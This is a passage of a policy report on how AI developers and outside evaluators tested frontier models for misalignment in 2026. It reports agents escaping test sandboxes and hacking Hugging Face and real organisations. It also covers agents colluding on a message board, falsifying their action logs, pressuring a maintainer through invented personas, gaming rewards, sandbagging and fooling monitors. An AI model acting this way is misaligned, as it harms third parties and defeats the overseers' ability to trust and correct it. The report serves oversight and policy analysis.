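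| OpenAI | o3: outside tests of autonomy and deception | GPT-5: High for biology, own deception tests | GPT-6 Astra: 10 biology tests, 16 misalignment tests |

### Counting the tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is detailed enough for a count of individual tests. The count below is this report's own. It includes each test that OpenAI ran and reported under a separate heading, and new analysis of the same test is not counted again. The count compares only weapons tests with misalignment tests. It leaves out tests of AI research skill, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and tests of hacking, which are evidence about both misuse and autonomy.

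| What the tests measure | OpenAI's own tests | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | 10, two of which OpenAI is retiring | SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific helped supply questions |
| Whether the model misbehaves | 8 | UK AISI ran two sets of tests, Apollo Research used six test environments |
| Whether the model can hide misbehaviour from monitors | 8 | UK AISI ran four tests |

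OpenAI gives numerical results for all three kinds. Most of its misbehaviour tests put the model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish a job. In one test, a second model that reviews risky commands has just blocked an action. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

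Another test checks whether a model will cheat on a hacking task. OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and hid a second copy of what the model had to obtain in nearby infrastructure that it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra left the decoy alone and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

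The test closest to ordinary work replayed 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. Astra took the last turn of each task, while another model simulated the software's responses. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged run, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

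The tests of whether models can hide their abilities are less reassuring. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra missed on purpose, compared with nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol missed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

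Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they don't show that it would sandbag a weapons test without being told to. But the news site Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being very worried that the model was sabotaging safety-related tasks it disliked.

OpenAI's reporting on misalignment had also grown since its previous cards. The number of categories of misaligned behaviour it tracks rose from 6 to 11. Its regular biology tests rose from 7 to 8, because it replaced two of its tests for the most severe biological risks with three new ones. The misalignment count grew faster, though categories and tests are different units.

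The biology tests are still better developed than the misalignment tests. One biology test uses 322 questions that virologists wrote and reviewed, and OpenAI compares the model's score with those of 36 human experts. For misalignment, OpenAI mostly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that the newer model behaves better but not whether it behaves well enough. One of the eight misbehaviour tests, which OpenAI calls "very simple", only checks whether the model admits that its search tool is unavailable.

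UK AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned challenge, a problem the decoy test had not revealed. UK AISI simulated hard hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior.

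OpenAI published these findings in its own card. Six days after the release, it also revised the alignment chapter to add that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

### How Google and Anthropic differ from OpenAI

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate parts on misuse and loss of control. By the author's count, misuse takes up 42 pages: 12 on CBRN, 7 on hacking, 15 on harmful manipulation and 8 on safeguards. Loss of control takes up at least 30 pages, which cover thresholds, automation of AI research, overall risk, and an alignment assessment that looks at cheating and overreach. Less than a year earlier, Google's approach to misalignment had been an exploratory addition to its main risk areas.

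Disclosure of outside testing is less even, and Google's is easier to find for weapons than for loss of control. Google's chapters on CBRN, hacking and manipulation each have a section on independent external testing. Its assessment of loss-of-control thresholds has none, although an earlier section describes external testing in general, which may have included tests for loss of control.

Google's chapter on CBRN also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Like OpenAI, Google now treats checking for this kind of misalignment as necessary before it can trust a weapons test. Its researchers have published further tests for scheming outside the cards. In one set, Gemini gets coding tasks in the company's real alignment research code, where a misaligned model could tamper with safeguards.

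Anthropic spreads its evidence over more documents. For Claude Mythos Preview, it reported tests under both its own scaling policy and the compliance framework it wrote for regulators. The system card's abstract lists the alignment assessment separately from those tests, which suggests that some of the alignment work goes beyond what Anthropic has promised regulators.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". A company that was letting its misalignment work decline would be unlikely to produce an estimate that made it look worse.

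Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card's sections on biological threats, autonomy, hacking and alignment risk. Anthropic presents alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment, so counting only the new card's pages would underestimate how much it has published. The card also includes a summary of a test of AI research skill by METR (2026). Anthropic was able to review and edit that summary.

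OpenAI came later to this kind of reporting. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, it discussed misalignment and internal deployment in a short section among its safeguards against hacking. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6*, after the July card, that OpenAI's alignment work still fell short of what readers would expect from Anthropic. The work was enough, though, to show that the model lied and overrode users' restrictions. The Astra card closed much of the gap two months later.

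### Why the timing proves little

Misalignment reporting grew while the laws were taking effect, but any of three other events in the same months could explain a longer chapter on alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July and the Astra card 3 September. That summer, the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the EU gained its enforcement powers, and OpenAI finished a model that it rated Critical for hacking.

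The Astra card contains some direct evidence that incidents account for part of the growth. OpenAI developed the decoy test after the Hugging Face breach, and its work on communication between AI agents drew partly on what it saw in that breach. UK AISI designed its new test around recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects.

More capable models also need different tests. A decoy that takes real hacking skill to reach would have revealed nothing about earlier models that lacked that skill. A developer may add such tests because they have become informative, regardless of what the law requires.

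Models have also become better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes each result weaker evidence. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research found such awareness in 50.6% of its samples at maximum reasoning effort. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time to test it.

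Anthropic's models also show signs of believing that they are being tested and acting on that belief. The company looks for these signs with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published the frequency but little on whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

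This criticism is fair because readers can't adjust for a bias of unknown direction and size. OpenAI partly addressed it by leaving out the Codex runs in which either model mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this would not exclude any runs in which a model was aware of being tested and didn't say so.

A developer could therefore double its misalignment tests and still know less about its model than before. System cards also do not show how many tests the developer would have run without a mandate.

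System cards and risk reports are more useful for ruling out a large displacement of misalignment and autonomy testing than for detecting a small one. If weapons and hacking tests had taken over the work of safety teams, all three companies probably would not have expanded their alignment reporting at the same time. But readers could not detect a reduction of one-seventh, like the one in American schools, because the documents change so much from one model to the next.

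### What public benchmarks leave out

The record looks much worse for public benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. In *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues examined how well these benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice.

The researchers first reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They excluded tests of pure coding or mathematical skill and chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions. More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and 30% came from BBQ, a test for social bias. The other four benchmarks covered reasoning, common sense, truthfulness and, in Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge.

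A language model then labeled each question with the capability or propensity in the Code, if any, that the question tested. To check these labels, the researchers had people label a sample of 597 questions.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performed reliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

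The zeros are less surprising given that general knowledge exams were not designed to test for loss of control, and a multiple-choice question could hardly show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues did not study the tests that developers build for their own safety teams. They also left SecureBio's biology tests out of their final six, although they recorded that OpenAI and Anthropic used them, so the study omits some dedicated misuse testing too.

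Despite the zeros, they conclude only that public benchmarks are not enough on their own to show that a developer has assessed its risks as the EU requires. That seems right, and it matters most for a developer with no safety team of its own. A company like OpenAI can run the missing tests itself, as it did with Astra's eight tests of hiding misbehaviour from monitors.

The study shows that developers had few ready-made tests for loss of control when EU law first required them to assess it, whereas SecureBio's biology tests were already available. It is not evidence of displacement, because the benchmarks already existed when the EU's duties began.

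One of the three gaps has since narrowed. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), developers now routinely report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro when they release a frontier model. Both are public benchmarks that researchers use to judge how close AI is to automating AI research. Some of the most capable models may already be close to the maximum score. If so, the benchmarks will soon be of little use for comparing them.

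### What companies hold back

Companies have good reasons to keep some weapons material secret. A detailed account of where a model succeeded in planning an attack could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, for instance, have never published their 60 questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so readers of the system card see a score but can't judge how hard the questions are.

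Misalignment tests are easier to describe in public than misuse tests, since a description of a decoy server would do little to help a terrorist. But a model trained on such details could learn to recognise the test. OpenAI describes its decoy test at length, which helps outsiders judge it but may make the design less useful in future.

A different gap concerns what a model can do before its developer adds safeguards. Astra refuses many biology questions, and a simple score does not distinguish refusing from not knowing the answer. On the Gryphon questions, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90%, so whether Astra exceeds the warning level depends on how OpenAI treats refusals.

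| Biology test | Score with refusals counted as wrong | Score with refusals counted as right | OpenAI's warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Fixing published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge (Gryphon) | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

OpenAI cautiously uses the higher figures. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but it gives a range rather than a measurement. Testing a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse would give a clearer answer. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so a change in the published score from one card to the next may reflect new safety training more than a change in ability.

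According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on biology and hacking. Tests of Mythos therefore give a better idea than tests of Fable of what the model could do for someone who got past Fable's safeguards.

Publishing results with and without a safeguard can be just as useful for misalignment as for misuse. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices, where ambiguous instructions gave them chances to leak data or make unauthorised payments. It then repeated the tests with a policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. If OpenAI had published only the results with the policy, readers would have seen the rate fall from 8.0% to 3.0% between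 the two models, but not the larger fall from 18.8% to 3.4% in how the models behaved without it.

The card doesn't give results both with and without safeguards for every test. The security company Gray Swan measured how easily instructions hidden in outside content could hijack Astra. Attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's safeguards were on for this test, so the figure doesn't show how much of the protection came from the model and how much from the safeguards.

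### Disclosing how companies use their own models

Misalignment might do the most damage with the least publicity when developers use models internally. A model that helps to build its successor could corrupt training data or plant weaknesses in code before anyone outside the company knew the model existed. The summaries that California requires stay confidential. Charnock and colleagues add that neither California nor the EU's Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments, and there is no standard way to report it.

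They propose a list of questions that developers could answer in public cards and private reports to regulators. It covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, including models that customers can also use. The questions fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how the model scores on benchmarks for AI research, how it differs from public models, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to it.
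- **Usage:** what tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, whether it has tried to make the model fool the monitors, and how the model scores on tests of misalignment.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

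The strongest objection is that answers could reveal trade secrets or help a misaligned model evade its monitors. Competitors who learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also do the same. Charnock and colleagues think developers can avoid most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that a company's reputation could still suffer if a regulator dislikes what it learns.

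To limit the burden, they suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They point out that companies already publish some of this voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that staff who used Mythos Preview reported being four times as productive on average, and it published the model's benchmark results before releasing it.

The Astra card answers several of the questions. OpenAI says its internal monitoring system can alert people who can stop the work, and it reports how often Astra evaded the monitors when instructed to. The replayed Codex tasks give outsiders an estimate of how the model would behave inside the company, but no record of how it actually behaved there.

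Full answers to every question would still not settle whether mandates displace misalignment testing. The list includes a question about how much computing power goes to running internal models, but none about how much goes to testing them or about the size of safety teams. It would help most if developers repeated the same misalignment tests on the 90-day schedule that Charnock and colleagues suggest for benchmarks. Outsiders could then see whether a company kept up that testing between releases, when it has no launch to publicise.

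## What outside evaluators and testing incidents show

The best-known outside testers of leading AI models are two government institutes and two independent groups. The American institute concentrates on misuse, the British one (UK AISI) tests for both misuse and misalignment, and the independent groups work mainly on autonomy and misalignment. Yet the most serious evidence of misaligned behaviour in 2026 came from tests of models' hacking ability, run by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. Some of the models went on to attack real organisations they had not been told to attack.

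### What each evaluator tests

The public record of CAISI, the US institute, fits its stated focus on misuse. It has tested GPT-5.3-Codex on long hacking tasks, and it attacks companies' safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on internal deployments that Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI non-public versions of their safety classifiers. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The companies used the results to strengthen the classifiers.

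The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. UK AISI kept loss of control in its programme and has continued to work on misalignment. Since the change, it has published the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues and its figures on self-replication, and has tested whether GPT-6 Astra would misbehave or hide from monitors.

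Many of UK AISI's most striking results still concern hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) found that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated takeover of a corporate network, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

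METR, a non-profit research group, works mainly on autonomy. During 2025 it measured the capabilities of several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, and began assessing risk as well. METR (2025) describes its pre-release study of GPT-5 as a big step forward in judging how much risk of catastrophic loss of control a model or its near successors might pose.

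METR also reviews companies' own risk reports. In one of these, a pilot report from October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned Anthropic models to be very low but not fully negligible. They said that Anthropic's scaling policy had so far taken effect mainly for misuse, and that they wrote the report as practice for duties the policy might impose later.

An outside reviewer with good access can usefully disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

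Apollo Research tests mainly for deception and sandbagging. It worked with OpenAI on the experiment in which o3 deliberately failed a chemistry test. It also tested GPT-6 Astra, but the results were inconclusive.

| Evaluator | Misuse | Autonomy | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Hacking tests, attacks on safeguards | Indirectly, through long hacking tasks | Not a stated focus |
| UK AISI | Biology uplift, hacking simulations, attacks on safeguards | Self-replication tasks | Sabotage, misbehaviour, hiding from monitors |
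| METR | Not a main focus | Long software tasks, AI research skill | Risk reviews, incident investigations |
| Apollo Research | Not a main focus | Not a main focus | Deception, sandbagging |

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's most ambitious project is its first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, on the AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models.

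METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That depends on what the agents can do, whether they would try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program, and they completed projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

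To judge agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests. It rated each by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it did to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish them or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

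METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment. Several of the misalignment tests in system cards are of these kinds, so counting the tests can mislead. A company could add a dozen more without giving an evaluator like METR much useful evidence.

To test Anthropic's safeguards, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside the company acting in place of a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. However, the monitors couldn't see his notes and brainstorming, and METR judged that they would have caught him almost immediately if they could. The most advanced models, by contrast, still do their hard thinking in written reasoning that monitors can read.

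METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The four companies took part voluntarily. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary, points out that no federal framework requires companies to submit to independent assessment of these risks. METR hopes to repeat the exercise regularly. It thinks regularly assessing a whole company suits misalignment better than the usual practice of testing one model at its public release.

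### Can governments and independent groups divide the work?

If METR and Apollo can do this work, it might not matter much that official testing is narrow. Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and software flaws that independent groups can't see, so it makes sense for officials to test for misuse while independent groups concentrate on misalignment. The independent groups have their own staff and budgets, so more work by CAISI on hacking doesn't take researchers away from METR. The timing fits this argument. CAISI announced its focus on misuse risks in June 2025, and over the next year METR went from testing single models to assessing four companies at once.

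Governments don't have to split misuse and misalignment tests between separate bodies. UK AISI runs weapons, hacking and sabotage tests, and having access for one kind of test probably makes it easier to arrange another.

The more serious weakness is that independent groups depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. A developer that refuses METR risks some bad publicity, while refusing the US government risks trouble with a release, as Anthropic and OpenAI learned in June 2026. When both need help from the same engineers in the last weeks before a release, the company has a reason to serve the government first. Only four companies took part in METR's assessment, and xAI was among the companies that did not.

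A developer's goodwill also affects what evaluators can publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to rely on the company's restraint.

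Terms have improved since that review began. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). For the November review of automated research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether that material mattered to its findings.

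While investigating the Hugging Face breach, METR's staff knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR acknowledges in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

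Independent groups have so far made up for the narrow scope of official US testing, but they can't guarantee that they will continue to. Outside testing is somewhat more secure in Europe, where signatories to the Code of Practice must normally bring in outside evaluators to assess loss-of-control risks as well as weapons risks.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark it later adapted for its decoy test of Astra. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they bypassed both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release.

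Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had a task that was impossible because of a flaw in the benchmark. They had found a way to produce the required answer without doing the task, but they assumed an automated grader would check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents got their answers, so the break-in did not help them pass.

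OpenAI found that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The company blamed four patterns of misalignment: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. One agent had decided against doing unauthorised harm to a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

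METR also found agents researching how to alter the records of their own actions. They succeeded in falsifying records in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale. This may be more worrying for testing than the break-in, because evaluators rely on those records to judge what a model did.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and later that month an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected software, which also wiped the agents' message board. The people leading the outage response did not know about the board, and the hacking tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face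 disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

OpenAI used software to scan its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many training runs and most internal coding, but had not switched it on for the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

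### Incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. All three began as hacking exercises from the security company Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

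Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept writing that everything it saw was part of a simulation. In September, after a longer study, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had shown both biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish a task), and it classed both as misalignment.

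In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers then reran the model from points in the transcript, with stronger hints that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

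Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it understood that its target was real, but that may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, in which the model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It dated from January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

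UK AISI detected an incident in its own testing on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which was common practice. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

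In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The institute had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It cautions that the events were few and that it can't be certain when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

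This case affects how much weight to give a company's own account. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, which appears to be accurate, but the same model tried to conceal its actions in a government institute's test.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a further group of less severe cases from its tests and internal use. Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Some of these cases happened outside hacking exercises, so a model can push past limits even when it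 hasn't been told to attack something.

By the end of August, METR (2026) had scanned its own tests and, unlike some other evaluators, found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It called the scan initial, and the scan may have missed a case, as Anthropic's first one did.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Fortune (2026) reports that the new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct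 reaction to the Hugging Face breach alone.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also says that outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards should verify that the test is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, state what the model may and may not attack, and monitor the run as it happens. In October the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

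Anthropic then built tests based on the accidents. In one, a model gets a faulty hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real situations.

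UK AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring during each run, and checks that the intended solution works. All three organisations therefore did more to detect misalignment, and none cited a legal duty as the reason. In Anthropic's case, work on misaligned behaviour displaced misuse testing, because the company suspended some misuse tests while it dealt with that behaviour.

### Useful evidence or a lucky accident?

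The incidents show that hacking tests can reveal misalignment as well as skill. Anthropic says they do this well because they reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. The runs in its own four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Few misalignment tests put a model under that much pressure for that long. Anthropic's audits before release, which did look for misalignment, did not reveal that it was this severe. A law that required only hacking tests might therefore produce more evidence about misalignment than its drafters intended.

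However, the exercises produced this evidence by accident. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The problem also didn't show up in the hacking scores. People found it by noticing a security alert or going back to read the transcripts, and in one case they didn't find it for about seven months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester discovered it | How |
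|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Second search of old transcripts |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | First messages 12 May, attack from 11 July | 19–20 July | Security alert and investigation |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Security alert about outgoing data |

Hacking tests also reveal only some kinds of misalignment. They are good at exposing recklessness and cheating, because they give the model a hard task and a reason to cut corners. They are much less likely to show whether a model would quietly corrupt safety research or deliberately underperform on a weapons test. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had any goal beyond its assigned task.

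Safer hacking tests may reveal fewer signs of misalignment by chance. Testers now tell models explicitly what they may not attack, and Astra's attacks on outside projects almost disappeared when UK AISI did this. Such instructions can therefore keep testers from seeing how a model behaves when nobody has thought to set limits. But the new monitors record attempted violations even when they block them, so testers can collect this evidence deliberately.

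The less flattering interpretation fits the summer of 2026 better, because in the worst cases models had already attacked real organisations before the testers understood what they were seeing. The remedy takes fairly little extra work, since hacking tests already generate long transcripts that a second model can search for misbehaviour. However, one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A government programme that recorded only whether a model completed the attack would miss far more misbehaviour.

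### Testing during training and from inside the company

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues for testing models during training instead of waiting until they are ready for release. The Hugging Face breach illustrates why this could help. The model mainly responsible was not intended for release, so a rule requiring tests before release might never have applied to it. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that complex cheating and severe unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on.

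Anthropic has already benefited from looking for problems early. In February 2026, it noticed Claude Mythos Preview gaming its rewards during training, for instance by addressing comments to a reviewer who didn't exist. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had led to this behavior. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or open to cheating.

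In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It would also give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. A developer that wants to prevent misuse therefore has another reason to look for misalignment during training.

If training rewards a model for passing a monitor, the model may learn to hide its behaviour from that monitor. Anthropic adjusted its new classifier to avoid this. Outsiders also rarely get the access they would need to test models during training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred before the one that became public.

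*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes providing that access by having outside evaluators work at a developer's offices. They would have access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of an employee doing the same kind of work. They would examine how the company monitors and restricts its internal agents, and whether its models stay aligned throughout their development. The assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

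The proposal builds on two narrow pilots, Rein's three weeks at Anthropic and the Hugging Face investigation. At OpenAI, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed his company to a continuing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

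Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets and damaging discoveries. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising outside evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and letting the company redact sensitive details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. They also concede that hosting evaluators takes staff time and "may slow or displace other work". A badly planned programme could therefore cause some of the displacement that people fear from misuse mandates.

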